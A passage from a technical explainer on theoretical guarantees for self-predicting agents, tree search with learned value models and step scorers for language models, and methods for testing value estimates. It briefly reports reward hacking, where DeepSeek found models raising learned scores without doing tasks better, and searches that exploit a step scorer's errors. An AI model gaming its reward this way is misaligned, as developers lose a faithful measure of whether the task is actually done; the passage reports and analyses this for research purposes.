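The first term shrinks with L in the same way as the leaf error shrinks with search depth. With γ = 0.9, it is below 0.1 for L = 22 and below 0.01 for L = 44. The remaining terms are one-step gaps along a hypothetical path on which the agent always takes the most damaging action, which it may seldom do in practice.

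If exploration gives each action a probability of at least τ/|A|, the agent follows any given sequence of k actions at least (τ/|A|)^k as often as an agent that chooses the sequence on purpose. A large prediction error on the hypothetical path would therefore raise the average error on the agent's own histories. If that average is small enough, the error on the hypothetical path must also be small, but the bound on it grows by a factor of |A|/τ with each action. With two available actions and τ = 0.01, this factor is 200.

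| Actions on the hypothetical path | Growth of the error bound | Average error needed to keep the bound at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 40,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 8 million | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 320 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

These figures are upper bounds on the error, and nobody has measured losses of this kind. The real error may be far smaller, for example if the agent can use its experience in one situation to predict how it will behave in others. The proof works however large the factor is, because L stays fixed and the average error approaches zero, so the factor times the average error eventually falls below any tolerance.

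Exploration increases each one-step gap by up to 2τ, and this part never disappears. Over the whole future it totals at most 2τ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Lowering τ to 0.001 reduces this to 0.02 but raises the growth factor from 200 to 2,000. The agent therefore comes within a distance ε of the optimum that depends on the exploration rate.

Kim and Lee's result is stronger in one respect than the original theorem, in which Catt and colleagues compare Self-AIXI with AIXI. AIXI may itself miss the best behaviour because it explores too little. Kim and Lee compare their agent with the true optimum and show that, with probability 1, its loss eventually stays below ε. They cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, AIXI included, achieves this for every ε below 1/4.

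### An agent that learns values without a model

Kim and Lee also apply their method to an agent they call AIQI, which has no environment model. It predicts the distribution of its own future return for each action, takes the action with the highest expected return, and explores at rate τ. Their proof is the first of its kind for an agent with neither an environment model nor a plan.

If the agent counts rewards over H steps, the return for an action is complete only H steps later. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors in turn, with N at least as large as H. Each predictor forecasts only every Nth return, and by then the previous return in its sequence is complete. The extra N − H steps leave room in the proof for hypothetical paths of that length.

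Because it lacks a model, AIQI may learn less than AIXI from data that another agent produced. In a simple version of Kim and Lee's example, an episode lasts ten steps and the only reward comes at the end:

- Choosing action 1 at every step earns 1.
- Choosing action 1 first and another action later earns 0.
- Starting with any other action earns 0.3.

Suppose the data come from another player, who keeps to action 1 in only 15% of the episodes that start with it. Those episodes return 0.15 on average, so AIQI learns to start with a different action and earns 0.3. AIQI chooses badly because the value it learned, though accurate, assumes the other player's later actions instead of its own. AIXI could infer the rules from the same episodes and earn 1. When AIQI generates its own data, exploration and improvement correct this in the long run.

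### The grain-of-truth condition

All of these proofs require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the learner's set of hypotheses contains the process that generates its data and gives that process a prior weight above zero. For Self-AIXI, the set of environments must contain the true environment, and the set of policies must contain the agent's own policy. For AIQI, the set must contain the true distribution of the agent's returns, which depends on both its policy and the environment.

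A Bayesian learner with a grain of truth ends up predicting well on the path it actually follows because its mixture includes the true process. If the true process has a prior weight of 1/1,000, the mixture gives every sequence of events at least a thousandth of its true probability. The learner's total excess surprise, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's, therefore can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even over an infinite future.

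A designer can try to meet the condition for the environment by making the set of hypotheses very large. This strategy is circular for the agent's own policy, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on the mixture ζ, and ζ depends on the set of policies. If the set lacks the agent's policy, the designer can add it, but the addition changes ζ, which may change the predicted values and therefore the agent's actions. The set then contains the agent's old policy but may lack its new one.

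The set of all computable policies does not contain the agent that reasons with it, because a Bayesian mixture over all of them is not computable, and neither is an agent that acts on that mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes the same circular problem for two agents that learn about each other. Each agent's best policy depends on its set of hypotheses about the other, and adding one agent's policy to the other's set changes what both agents do. A solution must be a fixed point, meaning a set large enough to contain the agents that reason with it.

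Catt and colleagues assume the condition for Self-AIXI without giving an example of a set that meets it. They suggest that a policy close to the optimal one would be enough for good performance, but leave the analysis for later work.

### How reflective oracles meet it

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, provide such a fixed point. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether another program produces a given output with probability above q, even if that other program queries the same oracle.

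A reflective oracle would run into contradictions if it had to give a definite answer every time. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the opponent is more likely to choose heads, then plays the best response. If the oracle predicted heads for the player who wins on a match, the other would choose tails. The first player would then choose tails too, so the prediction would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold q in the question, which is 1/2 here. It answers yes half the time, both players choose heads with probability 1/2, and the answers are consistent.

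Self-AIXI can use such an oracle to determine which of two actions has the higher predicted value, with ties broken at random. The whole agent is then a program with access to the oracle. If ζ covers all policies that such programs can produce, it includes the agent's own policy. The same construction covers environments that contain other agents of this kind. Wyeth notes that the construction repairs this gap in the Self-AIXI paper, and Meulemans and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses may use the predictor itself.

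The solution is an existence proof. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close any guess is. No practical agent has a set of hypotheses like this. A neural network that predicts the agent's next action can represent only some policies, and training may not find the best of them.

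### Agents that model themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study use one mixture over *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. The mixture predicts the agent's next action in the same way as its next observation, so an action can be evidence about the environment.

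This matters most when the environment contains similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes where the other player is an exact copy and 0.2 to universes where the other player cooperates at random half the time. If the agent takes its own choice as evidence of what a copy would do, its expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. If it treats the other player's choice as independent and equally likely to go either way, the expected payoffs are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

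An agent that predicts its own behaviour can plan fully by keeping the mixture's predictions of what follows each action but replacing the predictions of its own actions with the best policy it can find. Meulemans and colleagues also define k-step planners, which are more practical because they learn a policy instead of planning in full. Self-AIXI uses the shortest plan of this type, with one maximizing step followed by predicted behaviour.

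An agent that predicts its own actions must also be able to consider actions it doesn't expect to take. If the mixture gives an action a probability of zero, the probability of what follows it is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives every possible history a probability above zero. A mixture that includes one universe in which everything happens at random meets this requirement.

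They prove that, with a grain of truth, these agents converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Kim and Lee obtain a stronger result for agents that explore at random. Their AIQI agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain much by changing only its own policy.

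Separate beliefs let people examine the agent's predictions about itself in isolation. Catt and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, provided that the predictor is Bayesian and not a black box. According to Wyeth, the choice between separate and joint beliefs makes little difference when the agent has a reflective oracle. The two mixtures then assign any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor, so either agent can learn what the other assumes.

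### Finite time and irreversible harm

A convergence theorem of this kind doesn't give a time by which the agent will be good enough. The limit of 10 bits on total surprise, for example, doesn't restrict when the surprise occurs. An agent may predict its own behaviour perfectly for a million steps on shore, then incur most of the 10 bits when it first enters the water.

Kim and Lee's theorem for AIQI shows how far the argument is from a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.9, two actions and a tolerated loss of 0.1, their conditions require an exploration rate of at most 0.001, and the agent must count rewards over 66 steps and use at least 104 predictors. The proof then applies only once the distance between the predicted and true distributions of returns is below about 5 × 10⁻¹³⁰, and it establishes that this happens eventually but not when. An actual agent may perform well long before that,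 but the theorem provides no evidence that it will.

The theorems also count only future losses. Suppose the swimmer explores with τ = 0.01 and must repeatedly cross between the islands. It swims well, but on each crossing it has a 0.5% chance of picking sinking at random. After 139 crossings it has more likely than not drowned, and in the long run it is certain to drown. Random exploration at a constant rate has this effect wherever a single action can do irreversible harm. Kim and Lee propose that later work analyse less crude exploration, for example by agents that look for informative actions.

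Catt and colleagues chose AIXI as their standard partly because earlier research by Cohen, Catt and Hutter found that agents guaranteed to approach the optimum in every environment are also certain to die. AIXI may avoid a danger it has never tested, but as a result it sometimes misses a better action.

Under Kim and Lee's definition of optimality, the exploring swimmer has zero loss after drowning. The definition compares an agent's value with the best value still possible after everything that has happened, and both values are zero once the swimmer has drowned.

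## Tree search with value estimates in language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, so a program can treat writing as a path through a tree. The root is a question or a task, each node is the text so far, and each branch adds more text. The program can follow several continuations, estimate which will lead to a correct answer, and extend only the best.

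In a board game, the rules determine the legal moves and the winner. To apply tree search to text, the designer has to decide how much text counts as one move, where the candidate moves come from and how to judge an unfinished answer.

### Nodes, branches and scores

A tree in which each move adds one token is far too large to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possibilities for the next two tokens, although most are nonsense. Programs therefore often add a longer piece of text with each move. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) notes that this makes the tree shallower but increases the number of possible moves at each node.

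In mathematics, the piece is usually one step of reasoning. *DeepSearch* (2025), a method that runs tree search during training, uses pieces of 256 tokens instead. Its solutions can have up to 16,384 tokens, so the tree can be about 64 pieces deep. In tests of piece lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer pieces gave narrower trees and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. When an agent works on a website, a node also contains the pages the agent has seen.

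Because the program can't list every possible step, it asks the language model to propose a few. A step the model never proposes has no node, so no exploration bonus can lead the search to it. If the model proposes the right step 5% of the time, five samples include it only 23% of the time, and 50 samples include it 92% of the time. Samples also tend to repeat one another. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, Mendes and Ritter (2025) avoid repeats by asking for one action at a time and forbidding those the model has already proposed, until they have five different ones.

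The scores can come from a separate value model. *KARL* (2026), a system for agents that search for information, trains one on complete runs of its agent, each labeled as a success or failure, to predict the chance of success from any point in a run. A value model with about 4 billion parameters was enough to guide the agent to better results.

A *process reward model*, or step scorer, instead judges the reasoning so far. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) interprets its score as the probability that some continuation leads to a correct solution with valid steps. This corresponds to the optimal value V*, while KARL's model estimates V^π, the value under the agent's own policy. The two can differ greatly, since a promising start to a proof may have a high V* but a low V^π if the model writing it almost never finds the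 rest.

The language model can also score its own steps. One method, a baseline in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), adds the log probability of a step to a score based on the model's yes-or-no answer to whether the step is valid. This needs no training, but the model may approve a wrong step because of the same misunderstanding that produced it.

The search may be Monte Carlo tree search or something simpler. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes two common alternatives. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, extends each of them and keeps the highest-scoring results. *Best-first search* always extends the unfinished text with the highest score. Tree search is usually compared with *best-of-N* sampling, which builds no tree. The model writes N complete answers independently, and a scorer picks one.

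### Actions that cannot be undone

Search has to return to earlier nodes to try other branches. This is easy with text, because the program can keep a copy of every unfinished answer. On a website, the back button may restore the previous page, but it doesn't undo an order the agent has placed or a message it has sent.

In some tasks, the agent learns the reward only by taking an action that would be hard to undo outside a simulation. WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents, scores how well a product matches the customer's request, but only after the agent clicks "Buy Now". Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a version of Monte Carlo tree search for language models, uses these scores to guide its search, so it has to buy products while it is still searching. It can do this because the simulation can reset after each purchase, whereas a real shop would charge for every product bought.

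Even reversible exploration has drawbacks. Mendes and Ritter mention the load on web servers and the risk that an agent with access to personal information will disclose it while trying different pages. An agent can reduce these risks by stopping its search before any irreversible action, or by predicting the result of an action instead of taking it, though prediction introduces model error.

### Self-taught lookahead

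Mendes and Ritter developed *self-taught lookahead* to improve a value model without rewards or human demonstrations. The method uses one language model as the policy, which proposes actions, and another as the value model, which scores the resulting pages. Only the value model learns. Its training target for a state s is

y(s) = γ max_a V(s′)

where s′ is the state after action a and V is the current value model's score. This is the Bellman equation without its reward term. The discount factor γ is 1.

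Suppose the agent is on a page of search results that the value model scores at 4 out of 10. The policy proposes five products to click on, and the value model scores their pages at 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. The new target for the results page is 8. The training example also describes the best action, the page it led to and the value model's reasoning for scoring that page at 8. After training, the value model writes a similar prediction of the next action and page before it scores a new state, so it can simulate one step of lookahead without visiting the page.

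The new information comes from the environment. A product page shows details that the list of results leaves out, so the value model can estimate the product page's value more accurately, and training uses that estimate to improve the one for the list. But the value model also estimates the value of the last page before the purchase, and no real outcome corrects that estimate. If the model consistently overestimates the value of the wrong kind of product, the training targets contain the same error.

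Taking the highest of five scores can also inflate the target. If all five products are equally good and the scores have independent random errors of 1 point, the inflation is about 1.2 points on average. Mendes and Ritter average five scores for every state, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

The WebShop training set had about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks, generated by short Monte Carlo tree searches guided by the value model's scores. In the tests, the agent used a greedy search, which takes much less computation. It scores the results of five proposed actions, keeps the best and continues from there. The table gives results for 500 new tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the policy and three attempts per task.

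| Value model | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.7 | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.6 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after self-taught lookahead | 72.8 | 36.6% |

Training raised the small model's success rate by 39% in relative terms. The trained model roughly matched GPT-4o, with a slightly higher average score and a somewhat lower success rate. Human experts succeeded in 59.6% of the tasks.

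A smaller test of 50 tasks compared a better estimate with a longer search. Greedy search with the untrained value model succeeded on 26% of tasks, and Monte Carlo tree search with the same model succeeded on 34%. Greedy search with the trained model succeeded on 46%, while LATS, which had access to real rewards but used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its value model, succeeded on 38%. Each task counts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

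The text in the training examples raised the average score more than the target values did. On the 50 tasks, training on the target values alone raised the average from 70.0 to 70.9. Adding the best action and the page it led to raised it to 74.4, and adding the reasons raised it to 78.3.

The method also worked for questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 500 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 56.4% to 61.8%, compared with 57.6% for a GPT-4o value model.

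In WebShop, the success rate fell back to 26% after a second round of training, about where it had started. Mendes and Ritter read the value model's predictions and found that the second simulated step often did not match the real shop. Results were better in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 and the effect of each step is easy to predict. Performance on puzzles from the training set rose steadily over the first three of four rounds. On new puzzles it fell at first and then rose, possibly because accurate judgements of finished puzzles take several rounds to improve the judgements of earlier steps.

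### What self-taught lookahead costs

Training the value model for WebShop took 4.5 hours on one GPU, which would have cost about $1.76 to rent in April 2025. Including this cost, the trained agent was 23 times cheaper than LATS and 5 times cheaper than greedy search with a GPT-4o value model. It also visited about half as many pages as LATS and never clicked "Buy Now" during its search.

Input to the small value model cost one fiftieth as much as input to GPT-4o at the prices Mendes and Ritter used. The total saving was smaller, partly because the total still included the cost of using GPT-3.5 Turbo to propose actions.

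None of these comparisons includes a baseline that spends the same budget on independent attempts and uses the trained value model to select among them. The experiment therefore shows that a better value estimate makes search cheaper and more successful, but not that search is the best use of the money.

### Checked answers and checked proofs

Mathematics often offers a more reliable training signal, because a program can compare a finished answer with the known solution. rStar-Math (Guan et al., 2025) uses this signal in a loop of search and training. A small language model proposes steps, tree search finds solutions, and a step scorer helps to choose among them. Cinquin and colleagues list rStar-Math among several projects that train both the language model and the step scorer on solutions from such searches, as in Expert Iteration.

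A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Two mistakes may cancel out, or the model may guess. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess is right half the time. A loop that trains on every solution with the right answer will therefore train on some bad reasoning too.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The search proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns the statements that remain to be proved. When none remain, the proof is complete and becomes training data for the network that guides later searches.

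A correct proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so a search cannot select one, however many it produces. A learned scorer that accepts 1% of wrong proofs will accept about ten out of 1,000, and a longer search will find more. The checker also gives the exact result of each step, so the search needs no learned model of its environment.

The checker doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to completion, so the search still needs a value estimate. An error in that estimate can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one. The checker also doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem. If someone mistranslates the problem into Lean, a valid proof may answer a different question. This is the same kind of error as a reward that doesn't match the designer's goal.

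### DeepSeek's failed attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step scorers and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, summarizes the reasons.

With step scorers, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned scorer also led to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the scorer to prevent this would have made the process more complicated.

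DeepSeek's tree search faced exponentially more possible continuations than a search in chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could trap the model in a local optimum, a solution that looks better than close alternatives but isn't the best. The value model that guided the search was also hard to train. Without a good one, the searches didn't produce better training data, so the loop of search and training could not start to improve the model.

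The method that DeepSeek chose instead, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, relies on repeated sampling. For each question, the model writes 16 complete answers. Fixed rules check the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running a program on test cases. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

(reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

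If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. This mean reward serves as a value estimate for the question. It is noisy, but it is calculated from finished answers, so there is no learned scorer for the model to exploit.

With this method, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Taking the most common of several sampled answers at test time raised it further, to 86.7%. The model also learned to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. This resembles search in some ways, but the model writes all its attempts in a single text, and no separate program keeps a tree or backs up values.

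DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, where rules can't check the answer. In the final stage of training R1, it used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

This is one developer's account of why two methods failed, not a controlled comparison, and it doesn't show that tree search cannot work for language models. It does identify the condition the loop depends on, which is that search must find better outputs than the model produces without it. AlphaZero could start with a poor value network because the results of finished games kept correcting it and there were few enough legal moves to explore. In open-ended text, a search guided by a poor value model may seldom improve on what the language model would have written anyway.

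### Step scorers against repeated sampling

Cinquin and colleagues tested several search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and a step scorer from the same developer. Best-of-8 sampling used the scorer only to choose among complete solutions, while the tree searches also used it to decide which partial solutions to continue or to score the complete solutions their simulations produced.

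| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common of 8 answers, no scorer | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Beam search, 4 solutions kept, 6 candidates for each | 71.8–71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

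None of the tree searches did better than best-of-8, although they generated considerably more tokens. Greedy search and best-first search were significantly worse, while the differences for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. Increasing the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20 did not help.

The last row shows that the language model wrote at least one correct answer to 79.8% of the problems, so it was not the main obstacle. The scorer often failed to pick a correct answer. Even in best-of-8, using the scorer was only 1.3 percentage points better than taking the most common answer.

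The scorer was also less reliable earlier in a solution, where the search relied on it most. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 used only the more reliable scores at the end. The version of Monte Carlo tree search in this experiment also used only those scores, because it completed each solution before scoring it. It had the best average rank among the tree searches. The scorer was also less accurate on types of problems that were not in its training data.

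The experiment covers one small language model and one scorer. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results for other scorers with the same weaknesses, but a better scorer could change the outcome. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) argues more generally that tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-N when the scores of individual steps are informative.

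*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists an accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for using a scorer in tree search. However, no single threshold can determine whether a scorer is accurate enough. A scorer that makes the right choice 90% of the time, independently at each step, makes ten right choices in a row only 35% of the time. It may also be much less accurate on the solutions that a search selects than on ordinary solutions.

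### How search exploits a step scorer

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how these errors affect a search that keeps only the highest-scoring step. They call an unfinished solution *viable* if it can still lead to the correct answer. The search fails at a step if a non-viable candidate scores higher than every viable one.

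For example, suppose the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, and a viable candidate is better than a non-viable one by twice the standard deviation of those errors. With one candidate of each kind, the non-viable one gets the higher score 8% of the time. With one viable candidate and seven non-viable ones, the search fails 29% of the time, and with 63 non-viable ones it fails 62% of the time.

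Joo and Klabjan conclude that sampling more candidates may not solve the problem, because it adds non-viable candidates as well as viable ones. But if one candidate in eight is viable, 64 candidates include about eight viable ones, and the search in this example fails only 7% of the time, less often than the narrower search. Independent errors therefore don't explain why a wider search would do worse when the share of viable candidates stays the same.

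When a scorer makes consistent errors, considering more candidates can make the search more likely to choose a mistake. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a kind of mistake that the scorer always prefers to a correct step, so the search chooses it whenever it appears. The chance that at least one candidate contains this mistake is 8% with eight candidates and 47% with 64.

The risk also accumulates with depth. If the search has a 2% chance of losing the last viable candidate at each step, it fails 18% of the time over ten steps and 45% over thirty. Beam search reduces the risk because several non-viable candidates have to outscore every viable one at the same time. This helps less when the candidates are similar, since the same error may raise all their scores.

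This calculation assumes that a search can't recover from a wrong step. But a model that has learned to check its work may correct the mistake later in the text, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes did. This makes unfinished solutions harder to score, because one that contains an error may still lead to a correct answer.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep a varied set of solutions. Their method adds up the scores of the solutions in a set, then subtracts

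B√(sum of similarities over all pairs)

where B reflects how large the scorer's errors may be and the sum includes each solution's similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose the search can keep two of three solutions. Two are almost identical and have scores of 0.90 and 0.89, and the third is completely different and has a score of 0.80. With B = 0.5, the similar pair gets 1.79 − 1.00 = 0.79, while the pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 gets 1.70 − 0.71 = 0.99. The search keeps the second pair, so one shared error is less likely to ruin both solutions.

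The method requires no further training. Joo and Klabjan report that it improved search with a step scorer by 17–35% on average and outperformed the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. It protects against errors that similar solutions share, but not against a scorer that overrates many different kinds of wrong solution.

### Larger budgets and equal costs

A search can also get worse with a larger budget because of its selection rule. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* tested AlphaZero-style search on the Game of 24 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell beyond a moderate number of simulations. When the PUCT selection rule was replaced with Gumbel sampling and sequential halving, the methods behind Gumbel AlphaZero, accuracy rose steadily with the budget. The language model and its value network stayed the same, so the earlier decline came from how the search used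 their estimates.

A search that improves with its budget may still be a worse use of that budget than repeated sampling. A fair comparison has to count all the computation. Greedy search with six candidates per step generates about as much text as six complete solutions of the same length, even though it returns only one. Beam search that keeps four partial solutions and samples six candidates for each produces 24 candidates at every level, compared with eight in best-of-8. With an equal budget, repeated sampling in Cinquin and colleagues' experiment would therefore have had more than eight solutions to choose from.

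Scoring also adds to the total computation. If the language model evaluates its own steps, each evaluation is another query, and a large step scorer may use as much computation as the model that writes the solutions. Elapsed time can differ even when the total computation is equal, because independent solutions can run in parallel while a tree search has to wait for scores before choosing what to extend. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls for a standard way to report computation so that readers can compare results.

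KARL combines the two approaches. At each step, its agent generates two candidates and continues with the one that the value model scores higher. KARL uses any additional computation to run more independent searches, keeping the number of candidates per step at two. It then chooses among the searches' final answers by score or by a weighted vote. Because the searches are independent, an error that ruins one need not affect the others.

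## Testing an estimate before relying on it

A learned scorer may be accurate on ordinary states but much less accurate on those a search selects. Good play doesn't rule this out, because search can hide errors in the estimates it uses. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) showed this with AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position.

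The program quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value network made many large errors and sometimes confidently predicted a loss in winning positions. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never seen in training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's performance dropped considerably when it played without search, using only its policy network. Testers therefore have to examine the value estimates as well as the agent's results.

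### Sampling states from the search tree

Training data come mostly from states the agent reached in play, but search also evaluates many others. To cover these, a tester can save the trees from a few hundred searches and sample states from each depth. Sampling in proportion to visits shows the errors that most affect the root values, while sampling evenly from all nodes gives more weight to states the search soon abandoned. Both methods miss actions the search never tried, such as C in the running example, so the tester should add those separately.

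Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) show in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* how much the choice of states matters. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, then compared the predictions it made several steps ahead with those it made when it saw the actual state of the game at that step. They used 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning.

The errors were generally larger on the early games, even though the network had once trained on similar states. They also tended to grow with the number of simulated steps, especially in the Atari games, where the simulated states drifted from the real ones beyond the five steps used in training. Averaging the error over only recent states at shallow depths would have hidden both problems.

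### Obtaining reference values

Each sampled state needs a reference value to compare with the estimate. The most direct way to get one is to start the agent in that state and let it play to the end. A single result is noisy, but the noise averages out over many states. With one game from each of 2,500 states, the average error is accurate to about 0.01. Comparing the actions in a single state takes many games from that state.

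*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero checked its own resignations. To save computation, the program resigned when its value estimates fell below a threshold. A resigned game could not show whether the estimate was too low, so the program played 10% of its training games to the end regardless of its estimates. It used these games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would come in games it could have won.

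Finished episodes measure the value of the agent's own play, so C will look bad if the agent can't find the good moves that follow it. In self-play, the opponent's weaknesses can also distort the results.

An exact solver avoids these problems, but it is practical only for small games, simple endgames and similar cases. Elsewhere, the tester can compare the estimate with the result of a much longer search. If that search evaluates leaves with the same predictor, it may repeat the predictor's error, so agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Agreement is stronger evidence if the search reaches finished games or uses an independent predictor. The search should also start from an empty tree, because otherwise the reference value will still include the lucky results that made a branch look good.

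### What to measure

*Signed error* is the estimate minus the reference value. Its average over a group of states shows whether the predictor is too high or too low there, but large errors can cancel out. In the running example, the errors for A, B and C are 0, +0.3 and −0.4, with an average of only −0.03. The tester should therefore also measure *ranking error*, which is how often the highest-rated action is not the best one and how much lower its value is. Here the predictor rates B highest, although C's value is 0.2 higher.

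A predictor is well *calibrated* if its estimates match how often the agent wins. For example, the agent should win about 80% of the games that start from states rated near 0.8. Calibration alone is not enough, because a predictor that rates every state at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if the agent wins half of its games, but it doesn't help the search choose an action.

The tester should calculate all three measures at each depth, separately for all sampled states and for the branches the search selected. Suppose the average error at depth ten is zero over all sampled states but +0.1 on the selected branches. The predictor has no general bias at that depth, but the search is selecting states that the predictor overestimates.

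Grupen and colleagues check value estimates without reference values by comparing the learned policy with the policy that a one-step lookahead on the value network would recommend. If the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both networks may have learned the same mistake. They also changed AlphaZero's training so that it sometimes chose actions with the value network. This change and a second one that targeted inconsistent values together reduced the disagreement by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%.

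### Varying the search settings

The tester then runs the complete agent, varying the prior weight, search depth and number of simulations one at a time. If the agent does better with a lower prior weight, the estimate probably has more influence than its accuracy justifies. If it does equally well with a weight of zero, the estimate adds nothing as a starting value.

If an agent performs worse with more search, its learned model, value estimates, or search rules may be at fault. Guei and colleagues found that planning usually makes up for errors in MuZero's model, but that very large search trees can still make play worse. When the correct model is available, the tester can repeat the test with it. If the decline disappears, the learned model was at fault. If it remains, the tester can replace the value estimates with reference values. If performance still declines, the likely cause is the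 selection or backup rule, since more search can hurt even with perfect leaf estimates.

Detecting small differences takes many episodes. With 400 games at each of two settings and win rates near 50%, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Reducing this to one point takes 5,000 games per setting.

### Looking for failures

A random sample will usually miss rare failures, so the tester should search for them. One method is to train an opponent to find them, as in the attacks on KataGo. Another method, which takes less compute, uses symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change its value, so if the predictor's estimate changes, it must be wrong for at least one version. Grupen and colleagues generated such versions of each training position and added the one whose estimate differed most to the training data. Combined with their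 other change, this cut the error on unfamiliar states by up to half. A symmetry check cannot detect an error that is the same in every version.

The tester has to repeat the whole test after every training round, because a new estimate leads the search to new states. Each test set should include both a fresh sample and known failures. Some of those failures should stay out of training, or the test will show only that the predictor has memorised them.

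### Disagreement among several predictors

Testing can't cover every state, so an agent also needs a way to recognise doubtful estimates while it searches. It can use disagreement among several predictors both to choose the search depth and to adjust the leaf values. At each leaf, the agent calculates the mean and spread of the predictors' estimates. It then adds a multiple of the spread to the mean to encourage exploration, or subtracts it to be more cautious.

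In *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles*, Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) used several value functions in a tree search, with different formulas for turning the disagreement among the functions into a score. The agent learned faster and performed better on Sokoban, Deep Sea (a test of exploration), and a simplified version of the game Montezuma's Revenge.

The method fails when all the predictors make the same mistake. Suppose the true value of C is 0.6 and five predictors rate it at 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25. Their standard deviation is only about 0.03, although their mean is 0.4 too low. A shared error like this is likely when the predictors have trained on the same data and those data contain few examples of C. The tester can check for shared errors by comparing the predictors' disagreement with their measured error on states that have reference values.

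### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

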